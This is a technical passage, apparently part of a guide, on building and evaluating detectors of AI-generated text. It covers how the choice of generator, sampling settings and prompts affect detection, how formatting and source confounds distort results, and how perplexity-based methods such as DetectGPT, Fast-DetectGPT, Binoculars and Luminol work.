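The choice of generator can change a detector's apparent accuracy by 20 percentage points. Shan and colleagues trained a classifier on 14 features for each of eight models. It separated human text from Qwen 7B's with 99.1% accuracy, and from GPT-OSS 120B's with 79.5%. In three of the four model families the larger version was clearly harder to detect, and in the fourth, Gemma, the two versions were almost equal:

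| Family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | 98.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen (7B, 72B) | 99.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama (8B, 70B) | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| Gemma (12B, 27B) | 98.2% | 98.1% |

In a smaller test with two proprietary models, the same method reached 82.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% on GPT-5.4 mini. A builder who generated all the machine text with small open models to save money would therefore overestimate how well these features work on the models people actually use.

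Popularity is a reasonable guide when choosing which models to include, but a detector trained this way can miss text from less popular models. For their mirrors, Emi and colleagues used several versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Gemini, all post-trained assistants. They left out base models because these produce worse text and few people use them. When they tested the resulting detector on RAID, a 2024 benchmark that includes older and weaker models such as GPT-2, it rarely flagged human writing as machine-generated but missed many machine texts.

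Emi and colleagues then found the 50,000 machine texts in RAID's training data that the detector had got most wrong, added them along with the 50,000 human texts paired with them, and retrained. Detection improved, but there were some additional false positives. They accepted this trade-off for the competition but not for their commercial detector, which they describe as worse at detecting text from these weak models but less likely to mislabel human writing.

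This choice may help explain Anand and colleagues' finding that Pangram flags very few continuations from base models. If Pangram still trains only on text from assistants, it hasn't been trained to recognize text from base models. But base models may also lack the style that gives assistants away, and the finding alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Pangram has detected text from new assistants more easily than text from old base models. Emi and Spero (2024), who sell the detector, report in *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* that it was more than 99% accurate on two updates to OpenAI's models without retraining. In July 2024 they found recall of at least 99.7% on GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 at a false positive rate of 1%. They note that new versions resemble old ones and that many open models descend from Llama or were trained on similar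 data. These results do not show how well a 2024 detector would work on the assistants of 2026.

To update the ageing MAGE benchmark, El Attar and colleagues added Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2 to its original 27 models, and kept texts from GPT-5.6 for testing only. Even so, nine in ten of the generators in their main dataset date from the original benchmark. Their average macro F1 was 0.74 when the training and test texts came from the same model family and 0.62 when the tested family was missing from training. A builder who adds every new family to the training data can no longer measure that gap, so holding one family back is worthwhile.

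Refusals can also affect the mix of models. Emi and Spero left Claude out of their first benchmark because it refused many requests and its answers needed too much manual cleaning. The published accuracy therefore did not cover one of the main assistants of the time.

### Temperature, top-p and repetition penalty

Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. If the model gives token *i* the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software draws it with probability

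pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ the sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens *j*.

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. In the earlier example, "budget" has a probability of 0.20 and "plan" 0.15, so "budget" is 1.33 times as likely. At T = 0.7 it is 1.33^(1/0.7), or about 1.5, times as likely, and at T = 0.3 about 2.6 times. Low temperatures therefore produce more predictable text. A related setting, top-p, removes the unlikely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the software draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

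Shan and colleagues tested whether their classifier depended on temperature. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same 1,000 prompts, 200 from each of five domains, at three temperatures. Accuracy was 82.2% at 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0. The type-token ratio was the most useful feature each time, while the entropy of the word counts, a measure of how evenly the counts are spread across different words, fell from second to fifth.

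The fall of 2.7 points is small next to the gap of nearly 20 between generators, but the test was mild in two ways. Top-p stayed at 0.9 throughout, which removed the least likely tokens even at the highest temperature. Shan and colleagues also seem to have trained a separate classifier at each temperature, since they rank the features separately for each. If so, the result shows that machine text remains detectable at all three settings, but not that a classifier trained on text generated at 0.3 would work on text generated at 1.0. A detector needs to work across temperatures when users don't reveal their settings.

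That situation deserves attention because of RAID, which Kirichenko summarises as six million texts from eleven models in eight domains, on which detectors failed when the method of drawing tokens changed. RAID's models are now old, but *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* compares 37 sampling configurations and supports the same conclusion. The small drop in Shan and colleagues' test is compatible with a large one in RAID because a classifier trained separately for each setting can adapt to it, while a detector with fixed rules cannot.

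A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the text before the next one is sampled. It prevents a weak model from getting stuck in a loop, but it also makes the model vary its vocabulary. Generating all the machine texts with a strong penalty tends to raise their type-token ratio, and a classifier may then learn to detect the penalty's effects instead of patterns typical of the model.

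Most chatbot users never change the sampling settings, so the provider's defaults are the natural choice for a detector of everyday machine text. Kirichenko used the defaults for two of his models and set both temperature and top-p to 1.0 for the other two. Shan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 for all their models in the main experiment. Uniform settings make generators easier to compare, while a range of settings makes the classifier less likely to learn any one setting.

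### How much the wording of the task matters

Kirichenko compared three versions of each of 45 tasks: the neutral and strict editorial briefs mentioned earlier, and one with instructions to avoid typical features of machine text. Four models answered each version twice, which gave 1,079 Russian texts after one failure. He scored the texts in four ways: an index of style features with weights fixed in advance, a trained classifier, average surprisal under a scoring model, and a language model judge. The table gives the average change from the neutral brief.

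| Procedure | Strict editorial brief | Brief to avoid typical features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Style index (0 to 100) | +3.28 | −1.77 |
| Classifier (probability of machine text) | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Average surprisal (higher means less machine-like) | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Judge model (0 to 100) | +0.51 | +0.52 |

The brief to avoid typical features made the texts score as less machine-like on the index, the classifier and the surprisal measure, but more machine-like according to the judge. All four changes were statistically significant. The strict editorial brief raised the index and the classifier's score. Its effect on surprisal was indistinguishable from zero, and its effect on the judge's ratings was too weak to pass Kirichenko's corrected significance threshold.

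The disagreement is real but depends on a crude measure. The judge gave 86% of all documents one of two scores, and its three runs on a single text differed by 4.8 points on average, about nine times the shift in the table. Averaging over 359 pairs can reveal a shift that small, but noise would hide it in any one document. The classifier's figures come from only 120 pairs in one genre, search-engine marketing. The fall in the index came from the formatting features. Without them, the same brief raised the index by 2.03 points.

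El Attar and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in a pilot experiment on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. One dataset consisted of continuations from MAGE, and the other of models' direct replies to the posts. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other. Performance depended heavily on whether the training and test texts came from the same model families, and the difference in prompts appeared to matter less.

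These findings are compatible because Kirichenko measured how far a score moved, while El Attar and colleagues measured how well a classifier sorted texts. Suppose a detector labels any text scoring above 60 as machine-written, and a stricter brief raises every machine text's score by 3 points. Only machine texts that previously scored between 57 and 60 change label. If most machine texts score around 80, accuracy barely changes. The same shift affects accuracy far more when many machine texts score close to the threshold.

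The two studies also used different kinds of prompts. El Attar and colleagues asked models to continue a post or reply to one, which are ordinary requests that leave the style to the model. They did not test personas or instructions about style, and they name both as future work. Kirichenko's briefs consist largely of such instructions. But when comparing briefs, he never trained on one model family and tested on another, so his experiment does not show whether changing the model family or changing the brief has the larger effect.

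A prompt probably has the largest effect when it gives the model a text to work from. Kirichenko cites CoAT, a Russian collection of 246,000 human and machine texts from 2024, in which a detector recognised freely generated text with 99% accuracy, machine paraphrases with 77% and machine translations with 62%. The generators also differed between tasks, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the prompt. But a paraphrase or translation takes its content and much of its structure from a human original, as do the rephrased abstracts in Shan and colleagues' collection. A single accuracy figure for all these tasks together mostly reflects the proportions in which they were mixed.

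## Removing clues left by source and formatting

Even when human and machine texts match in topic and length, the human texts usually come from web pages, PDFs and older datasets, while the machine texts come straight from a model's API. Each source leaves marks, such as stray spaces, missing capitals or duplicated paragraphs. A classifier can learn these marks instead of differences in the writing itself.

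### High scores without knowledge of authorship

Adam and colleagues illustrate the problem with samples from two datasets. In Scientific Papers, the human sample is all in lower case and has spaces before punctuation ("stored grains , food and fiber crops ."), while the machine sample has ordinary capitals and spacing. In HC3 Plus, a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, the human sample has the same extra spaces and ends with the emoticon ":-)". The machine sample is more formal and lacks a space between two sentences ("economy.Additionally").

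The rule "human if there is a space before a full stop" labels all four samples correctly. If the rest of each dataset looks the same, the rule will also do well on test texts from those datasets. But it would label almost every normally typed essay as machine-generated, because people rarely put a space there.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, found that trained classifiers relied on a clue of this kind. They computed 38 features of vocabulary, grammar and layout for texts from two 2025 detection competitions, PAN CLEF and COLING. One classifier trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 0.969 on that competition's test texts and 0.672 on COLING's. Using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it, they found that the variety of parts of speech mattered most to the classifier trained on PAN CLEF, and the number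 of paragraphs to the one trained on COLING.

Among the COLING texts that Pudasaini and colleagues' best classifier labelled correctly, the median was 1 paragraph for machine texts and 17 for human texts. They call this a formatting artefact, and their counting method supports that explanation because it treats every stretch of text between two line breaks as a paragraph. The correctly labelled human texts had a median of 212 words, or about 12 words per "paragraph", which is closer to the length of a printed line. Many of these texts may have kept the line breaks of the page they came from.

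The classifier often mislabelled human texts that had no paragraph breaks. It labelled 2,753 of 3,720 human texts as machine text, a false positive rate of 74%, and the median for those texts was 1 paragraph. Its F1 for machine text on the same sample was still about 0.81, but labelling every text as machine text would have given 0.77.

Neural detectors can learn confounds too. *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Borile and Abrate, 2025), cited by Kirichenko, attributes poor results on new data to correlations with language and domain that hold only in the training set.

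### Near-perfect scores on public datasets

In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024), Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues investigated whether detectors scored up to 99.9% in competitions because they were good or because the data were easy. They fine-tuned a neural detector on each of more than a dozen datasets, and ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, without training them, on the English ones. All three had an F1 of at least 0.93 on the original HC3, which suggests that its texts are easy to classify. On DAGPap22, a set of scientific excerpts, the fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.968, Fast-DetectGPT 0.562 and Binoculars 0.333.

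The trained detector may have done better on DAGPap22 because it found a clue peculiar to that dataset. But the gap could also have arisen because training on similar texts helps for legitimate reasons, and because the other two detectors used small, old scoring models.

Gritsai and colleagues also altered the texts, replacing words with synonyms in one test and reordering sentences in another. Each time, they measured how far a text's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) moved. They expect the embeddings of human and machine texts in a good dataset to move by similar amounts. They concluded that every dataset failed at least one of their checks.

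These checks are hard to interpret. RuATD, a Russian dataset, had the largest difference between human and machine texts on both tests, yet the fine-tuned detector did worst on it, with an F1 of 0.765. Neither test is designed to detect specific clues such as spacing, so a builder still has to search for them directly.

### Removing repeats, boilerplate and refusals

A data audit can begin by looking for text that doesn't belong to the document. Kirichenko had 1,882 Russian documents, 803 of them written by humans. He removed menus, sidebars and comment threads from the human documents; the threads alone came to about 680,000 characters in 67 documents. He also rejoined 6,955 words that page layout had split with hyphens at line ends. All 124 documents with such hyphens were human-written, because the machine texts had never been through a PDF.

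Repeated sentences were a bigger problem. Before he corrected the data, repeats made up more than 10% of the sentences in 97 of 837 human documents, mostly because of faulty extraction, and in none of the machine documents. His classifier wrongly flagged 49.5% of the human documents with heavy repeats and 11.6% of the others. Among texts from the news site Lenta, it flagged all 28 with heavy repeats and none of the 32 without, so the extraction fault effectively determined which texts were flagged.

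The first scan for repeats covered only the human texts, and Kirichenko described the defect as one-sided before a later scan of both classes confirmed it. After the correction, 17 human documents still exceeded the limit. He inspected them and found ten extraction errors, four genuine repeats (three doubled bibliographies and a block of interview questions) and three cases he couldn't resolve. A program that deleted every repeat would have removed real content from some of these documents.

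Cleaning can also change the mix of texts. Removing repeated text put 34 human-written documents below the 700-word minimum, so they were dropped from the dataset. Of these, 28 were news, so the news group shrank by about 16%.

The builder should remove refusals from the machine-generated texts, since a sentence such as "I can't help with that request" reveals the label. The builder also has to remove the human text paired with each refusal. Otherwise, topics that models refuse to write about would appear only in human texts and become a sign of human writing.

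### Normalising both classes

Normalisation converts all texts to the same conventions for capitals, spacing, quotation marks, line breaks and markup. The builder should run the same program over both classes, even if most of its rules change only the human texts.

A program can delete the space before a comma, but it cannot reliably restore the capitals in a scientific paper converted to lower case. The builder can look for the original papers, or convert the machine texts to lower case too and give up capitals as a feature. If the builder converts them, the detector must also convert every text it receives. GPTZero similarly removes extra whitespace from a document before scoring it.

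Processing both classes with the same program can still leave clues. One of Kirichenko's features measured the similarity between paragraphs. His software computed it for every machine text but failed on 183 human documents, including every text from Lenta and another news site, Gazeta.ru. Filling these gaps with a placeholder would mark the texts as human. Kirichenko left this feature out of his main classifier. A builder can find such cases by counting missing values separately for each class and source.

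### Training on the clues alone

A nuisance-only baseline is a classifier that receives only information that should not reveal authorship. If it separates human from machine-generated text well, the dataset contains a confound. Kirichenko trained several of these baselines and tested them on 18 grouped splits. Five of the test sets contained only human texts, so AUROC could be computed only for the other 13.

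| Input | Median AUROC | Median false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Source identifier | 1.000 | 100% |
| All 22 features, including layout | 0.997 | 3.8% |
| Four layout features | 0.978 | 1.2% |
| Genre | 0.667 | 100% |

The source identifier names the website, archive or generator that a text came from. Each source supplied only human texts or only machine texts, so the name alone almost determines the label.

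A classifier can have a perfect AUROC and a false positive rate of 100%, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the classifier gives every human text from an unfamiliar website a score of 0.6 and every machine text 0.99. The AUROC is 1 because every machine text scores higher than every human text, but with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all the human texts as machine-generated.

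The layout result matters more in practice, because a detector rarely receives a source identifier but often receives headings and bold type. Four layout features separated the classes nearly as well as all 22 features did, with fewer false positives. The full classifier's high score is therefore weak evidence that it detects machine wording. But the classifier may not rely on layout, since the other features might separate the texts without it. The builder can test this by retraining without the layout features, or by changing the layout and scoring the texts again.

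The builder can train a baseline classifier on punctuation and spacing alone by replacing every word with the same placeholder. If the classifier scores high, the builder should check which marks are responsible, because punctuation is also part of a writer's style.

### Splits that keep related texts together

A random split assigns each text to training or test data separately, so texts that answer the same prompt can end up on both sides. Suppose a dataset has 40 essays on four prompts:

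| Prompt | Human essays | Machine essays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Should zoos close? | 2 | 8 |
| Should schools ban homework? | 8 | 2 |
| Describe a train journey | 2 | 8 |
| Describe a family meal | 8 | 2 |

A classifier could learn that essays about zoos and trains are usually machine text and that essays about homework and meals are usually human. With a random split, the test essays have the same four topics, and the classifier gets about 80% of them right without using style. A grouped split puts all the essays on a given prompt in either the training set or the test set. If the classifier trains on zoos and homework and the test essays are about trains and meals, the topic words no longer help, and its accuracy drops to about 50%.

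Pairing would have given each prompt equal numbers of human and machine essays, but paired texts also need a grouped split, which keeps both halves of a pair in the same set. A random split can put the human half in the training data and the machine half in the test data. The classifier then learns to associate their shared topic words with the wrong label, which can make it look worse than it is.

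In Kirichenko's data, nearly all of the 45 tasks have 24 machine texts each. If he had held out a random fifth of the texts for testing, each machine text in the test data would have had about 18 others from the same task in the training data.

Texts can share more than a prompt, so his 18 splits held out topics, sources, authors, generators, briefs, genres or a time period. The median false positive rate across the splits was 3.8%, but the rate was 31% when he held out texts about search-engine marketing. Three of the splits had the same 392 test texts, so they count as one result.

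Grouped splits cannot fix a dataset in which source and label coincide. If all the human texts come from websites and archives and all the machine texts come from models, a classifier can learn to recognise traces of web extraction, and it can recognise them on a held-out website too. Kirichenko therefore warns that his high scores do not transfer to a setting where human and machine texts come from the same source, such as a single site that accepts submissions. Detectors mostly operate in that setting, and measuring their performance there requires sources that supply both kinds of text.

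### Retesting after harmless changes

The final check is to change something unrelated to authorship and see whether the classification changes. Kirichenko chose 60 documents in advance and scored them with several versions of his classifier, each trained on a different grouped split. The table gives the average share of versions whose classification of a document changed.

| Change | Verdicts changed |
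|---|---:|
| Reordering paragraphs | 5.5% |
| Changing the markup | 2.3% |
| Correcting punctuation | 1.7% |
| Removing headings | 0.3% |
| Replacing long dashes | 0% |

Most documents were stable, but one machine-generated article changed when he removed the markers from its 76 bold fragments. His software strips such markers anyway and saves two versions of each text, one full and one with only the prose. The full version stayed identical, at 14,485 characters. But the software also used the markers to recognise headings, so without them it counted some headings as prose, and the prose version grew from 5,540 to 5,792 characters.

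All six versions of the classifier that scored this article gave it a probability of at least 0.97 of being machine text before the change, and no more than 0.23 afterwards. The words were the same, but the software had passed different numbers to the classifier. Kirichenko concludes that builders should keep to one version of their cleaning software and publish that version along with the classifier.

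The changes themselves need checking. Kirichenko also lengthened texts by repeating every fourth sentence, which changed 45% of verdicts, all from machine to human. Shortening them by a similar amount changed only 1.5%. He first blamed length, then withdrew that explanation. Repetition puts identical sentences side by side, so the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies more, and one of the features measures this variation. Human texts in his data scored higher on this feature, which he attributes mostly to repeats left by faulty extraction. This seems doubtful, because only 17 of the 803 human documents still had heavy repeats, too few to explain a higher median.

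Adam and colleagues built a larger test of formatting for GPTZero. They removed the bold type from copies of about 2,000 documents and merged list items into sentences in copies of another 2,000. About 60% of the documents were machine-generated. The team does not report the scores.

### When formatting is a real sign

Cleaning can remove evidence of authorship as well as confounds. Chat assistants often choose headings, lists and bold type themselves, and people have their own punctuation habits. A builder can start by asking whether a feature came from the author or from later processing. In the human sample from HC3 Plus, the space in "There 's" almost certainly came from a program that splits text into words. The emoticon in the same sample was probably the writer's choice, so it is evidence of how that person writes.

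Formatting can be an unreliable sign of machine authorship even when a model chose it. Different instructions can change the formatting even when the author stays the same, as Kirichenko's experiment with task wording showed, and a submission form that accepts only plain text removes it altogether.

To measure how much formatting helps detection, a builder can train one classifier with layout features and one without, then test both on human and machine texts collected in the same way. For example, volunteers could submit some essays of their own and some from a chatbot through the same online form. If the classifier with layout features does better on these texts, the collection process can't explain the improvement. If the human and machine texts were collected in different ways, the classifier with layout features would do better even if those features revealed only how each text was collected.

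## Perplexity and other features based on word probabilities

One group of features is computed from the probabilities that a scoring model assigns to a text's tokens. Perplexity summarises these probabilities in a single number, and most of the other features in the group are designed to correct one of its weaknesses.

### Calculating perplexity

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) is the bit. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds a bit. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal:

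perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

Here is the calculation for two very short texts of four tokens each:

| Token probabilities | Surprisals in bits | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| 1/4, 1/16, 1/2, 1/32 | 2, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | 8 |

A perplexity of 8 means that the next token was, on average, as hard for the scoring model to predict as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Many papers use base *e* instead of base 2 for both the logarithm and the exponent, which gives the same perplexity. Many detectors also use the average log-probability, or log-likelihood, which is the average surprisal with its sign reversed. It ranks texts in exactly the reverse order of perplexity, so findings about one apply to the other.

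### Scoring model, tokenizer and context

The same text has a different perplexity under each scoring model. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used five scoring models to measure the perplexity of human and machine answers to the same questions. The machine answers came from ChatGPT in one dataset and from Mistral 7B in the other. The table gives median perplexities under the smallest and largest GPT-2 models in the study.

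| Scoring model | Human (ChatGPT dataset) | ChatGPT | Human (Mistral dataset) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 44.3 | 11.4 | 40.4 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 26.4 | 6.4 | 25.1 | 10.0 |

Flagging every text with a perplexity below 30 might be reasonable with GPT-2 Small, but the same threshold with GPT-2 XL would flag more than half of the human answers. GPT-2 XL had a lower AUROC than GPT-2 Small on the ChatGPT dataset (0.892 against 0.910) and a higher one on the Mistral dataset (0.931 against 0.907), so the larger model was not clearly better at separating human from machine-generated text.

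The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects perplexity. Suppose one tokenizer keeps "beekeeper" whole, with a probability of 1/64, and another splits it into "bee" (1/32) and "keeper" (1/2). The word's total surprisal is 6 bits either way, but the average per token is 6 bits with the first tokenizer and 3 with the second. Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are therefore not comparable.

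La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, suspect that the tokenizer also causes larger failures. They tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two detectors explained below, on news articles in 18 languages. Binoculars missed 0.3% of the machine texts in English and an average of 82% across all the languages. Fast-DetectGPT missed 1.7% in English and an average of 58% across all the languages. They point out that tokenizers break words into more fragments in languages with other scripts or many accents. But their own detector missed only 8.7% on average with the same kind of tokenizer, so fragmentation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The scoring models were probably also trained on much less text in most of these languages.

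A token is easier to predict when the model has more of the preceding text. Language models accept only a limited number of tokens, so software splits long documents into overlapping windows or cuts them short. Baidya and colleagues used windows of 512 tokens that advanced by 256, while La Cava and Tagarelli used windows of 2,048 that advanced by 1,024. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit with 36 text detectors, cuts most texts off after 512 tokens. A builder has to use the same settings for every text, because changing the window changes the perplexity of the same text. In very short texts, a few unusual tokens can dominate the average.

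### Why perplexity alone misleads

A detector usually receives a text without the prompt that produced it. If someone asks an assistant for a story about a beekeeper on a submarine, the assistant is almost certain to mention bees and periscopes. The scoring model is given only the story, so it assigns those words low probabilities when they first appear. Machine-generated text on an unusual subject can therefore have a high perplexity even though every word was predictable to the generator, which had the prompt.

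The model used to compute perplexity is usually not the one that generated the text, so phrases that a recent assistant uses very often may have low probability under a model from 2019. Human text can also have low perplexity, for instance when it follows a set formula or its author has a limited vocabulary, as some non-native writers do.

Detectors may also mistake human text for machine-generated text if it was in the scoring model's training data, because training raises the probability the model assigns to that text. Many membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, rely on this effect and, like detectors, look for unusually high probability.

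Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, proved that the two tasks share the same ideal score:

ideal score = probability of the text under the model ÷ probability that people would write it

For detection, this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that no other score detects more machine texts at the same false positive rate. For membership inference, the proof assumes a model that has unlimited capacity and fits its training data perfectly, an assumption real models do not meet.

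Perplexity reflects only the top of the fraction, the text's probability under the model. A standard legal disclaimer has low perplexity, but people write it often too, so the ratio can be close to 1. Nobody knows the true probability of human text, so detectors have to estimate it or find a substitute.

Koike and colleagues then tested 15 methods from both fields on both tasks. The methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Binoculars, a detector, was on average the best method at both. Humans wrote all the texts in the membership test, so a method that does well there gives some human texts more machine-like scores because a model trained on them. The experiment did not measure how many false accusations this causes. Models usually go through their training data only once, so the effect is probably strongest for text that appears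 in the data many times.

To check whether a detector flags human texts because its scoring model saw them in training, a builder can compare false positive rates on human texts written before and after that training. If the scoring model is GPT-2, released in 2019, texts from 2020 to late 2022 are too recent for the model to have seen and mostly too early to contain chatbot writing. There is no such period for a scoring model trained in 2025, because texts too recent for it to have seen were all written after ChatGPT's release.

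### Log-rank

Log-rank is the average logarithm of each token's rank, which is its position when the scoring model lists all possible tokens from most to least likely. GLTR had already used these ranks to colour words.

For tokens with ranks 1, 2, 1 and 64, the base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 0 and 6, which average to a log-rank of 1.75. The average rank is 17. If the last token had rank 6,400 instead, the average rank would rise to 1,601, while the log-rank would rise only to 3.4. A rare name or a typing error therefore affects log-rank less than it affects average rank.

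Ebrahimi and colleagues compared these scores on BBC news articles from the XSum dataset and machine-written versions from five models. The average AUROC was 0.71 for plain rank, 0.85 for log-rank and 0.87 for log-likelihood. Taking the logarithm of the rank helped, but log-rank did no better than log-likelihood. Log-rank also ignores the model's confidence, since a first-place token counts the same whether its probability was 0.9 or 0.1.

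### Probability curvature

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the log-probability of the whole text under the scoring model.
2. Blank out some of the words and have a second model fill the gaps, several times over. Ebrahimi and colleagues' version makes ten variants by default, with 30% of the words blanked out in each.
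3. Compute the log-probability of every variant.
4. Subtract the variants' average from the original's log-probability and divide by the variants' standard deviation.

Suppose a machine text has a log-probability of −200, and its variants average −210 with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. A human text might have a log-probability of −260, with variants averaging −262 and the same standard deviation, for a score of 0.5. The method assumes that a machine text lies near a peak in the model's probabilities, whose shape is called "curvature", so almost any small change makes the text less likely.

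The comparison partly solves the problem of the missing prompt because the variants keep the submarine and the bees. The odd subject lowers the probability of both the original and the variants, so most of its effect cancels out. In Koike and colleagues' terms, the probability of the variants substitutes for the unknown probability of human text.

DetectGPT is slow because the scoring model has to process every variant. Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, avoids generating any. At each position it takes the preceding text as given and looks at all the tokens that could have come next:

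score = (log-probability of the actual tokens − expected log-probability) ÷ standard deviation

The expected value is the average log-probability of tokens drawn at random from a model's own predictions, and software can calculate it directly. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and, at every position, the model assigns probability 1/2 to one token and 1/4 to each of two others. The log-probability in bits is −1 for the first token and −2 for the others, so the expected value is −1.5 per position. The standard deviation of the total log-probability for the whole text is 5 bits.

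| Times the text uses the likeliest token | Actual log-probability | Expected | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 | −130 | −150 | 4 |
| 50 | −150 | −150 | 0 |
| 30 | −170 | −150 | −4 |

Text drawn directly from the scoring model has an average score of 0. Low temperatures and similar settings favour likely tokens, which raises the score. Text by a person who often chooses less likely words has a negative score.

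### Binoculars and cross-perplexity

Binoculars, by Hans and colleagues, uses a second model to estimate how predictable a text should have been:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

The log-perplexity is the average surprisal of the actual tokens under the first model. The log cross-perplexity measures the average surprisal of the first model's predictions under the second model. At each position, the software multiplies the second model's surprisal for every possible token by the first model's probability for that token and adds up the results, then averages these sums over the text. Both models need the same tokenizer.

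Here is one position with three possible tokens:

| Token | First model's probability | Second model's probability | Second model's surprisal | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| bees | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| honey | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| hives | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.50 |

The products add up to 1.75 bits. The ratio at this position is 0.57 if the text continues with "bees", whose surprisal under the first model is 1 bit, and 1.14 if it continues with "honey", whose surprisal is 2 bits. Low ratios suggest machine text.

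Two texts with the same perplexity can therefore be classified differently. Suppose both have a perplexity of 8, or 3 bits per token. In the submarine story, many words could plausibly come next, so the log cross-perplexity is 4 bits and the score is 0.75. In a human email about a meeting, both models give most of the probability to the same few words, so the log cross-perplexity is only 2.5 bits. The email's score is 1.2 because its writer chose less predictable words than would be expected in that context.

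The correction is only partial, because neither model is given the prompt. It also takes more computation than perplexity, since two models process the text and the software goes through the whole vocabulary at every position.

Dividing surprisal by a second quantity does not always help. One membership inference method, which divides a text's surprisal by its compressed size, ranked 10th of 15 at membership inference in Koike and colleagues' tests but 14th at detection. Machine text tends to have both lower surprisal and a smaller compressed size, so the division removes much of the difference between human and machine text. A useful denominator has to vary more with topic and context than with whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

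### How surprisal varies along a text

An average hides the order and spread of the individual values. These three sequences all average 3 bits:

| Surprisals in bits | Variance | Average change between neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2, 4, 1, 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The variance separates the first sequence from the other two, and only the change between neighbours separates the second from the third. DivEye's nine features cover both. GPT-who, a detector from 2024, computes several features from surprisal to measure how evenly a text spreads its information. Other detectors compare the perplexity of whole sentences, which is one of the measures called burstiness.

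Min-K%, a method from membership inference, averages only the most surprising tokens in a text. Applied to the top half of the last sequence, it would average 4 and 5. Koike and colleagues found that it matched or beat strong detectors on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, although Binoculars did much better. The most surprising tokens apparently carry much of the useful information. But they also include typing errors and unusual names, so this feature depends heavily on clean data.

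### The shuffling test

La Cava and Tagarelli's detector, Luminol, measures how much a text's perplexity changes when its sentences are shuffled. They expect shuffling to disrupt machine text more than human text, because they think sentences in machine text depend more closely on their neighbours.

The program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, keeping the paragraphs in order. If the text is a single sentence, it shuffles the words. It then computes the perplexity of the original and shuffled texts with GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and combines the two numbers in five ways. If the perplexity rises from 8 to 12, the sum is 20, the difference 4, the ratio 1.5, the natural logarithm of the ratio 0.41 and the percentage increase 50%. The program checks whether each value is more typical of human or machine text in that domain, and classifies the text by majority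 vote.

On RAID, the 2024 benchmark, the average error rates over eight domains were as follows.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Luminol | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Log-rank | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Log-likelihood | 4.8% | 5.0% |

Luminol had the fewest false positives, and Binoculars missed the fewest machine texts. Luminol did worst on scientific abstracts, where it missed 15.3% of the machine texts. Most of the texts it missed there came from one family of models.

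La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot, but it needs human and machine texts from each domain to establish what is typical, and someone has to specify the domain of each new text. The false positive rate also depends on the scoring model, and rose by 6.1 percentage points when GPT-2 replaced GPT-Neo. They describe this increase as slight, but a school that checks 1,000 human essays would get about 60 more false accusations. The sum of the two perplexities also reflects ordinary perplexity, so the low error rates do not show how much the shuffling contributes.

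### Learning how much each probability counts

Fast-DetectGPT adds up the raw log-probabilities of the tokens. AdaDetectGPT first transforms each log-probability with a function learned from example texts, so a very rare token, for example, can count for more or less than its raw value.

A language with only two words, "yes" and "no", shows why a learned function could help. Suppose the generator writes "yes" 55% of the time and people write it 95% of the time. A scoring model that matches the generator assigns "yes" a slightly higher probability than "no", so human text has the higher average log probability. The difference is small, about 0.08 in natural logarithms, and it is the opposite of what a detector needs if it treats higher probability as a sign of machine text. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Fast-DetectGPT does, makes the difference larger but doesn't reverse it, whereas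 a learned function can.

The function improved AUROC by 12.5% to 37% over the best rival method when the scoring model was also the generator, and by up to 20% when it was not. A later paper, *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), describes such a simple function as insufficient to improve accuracy substantially.

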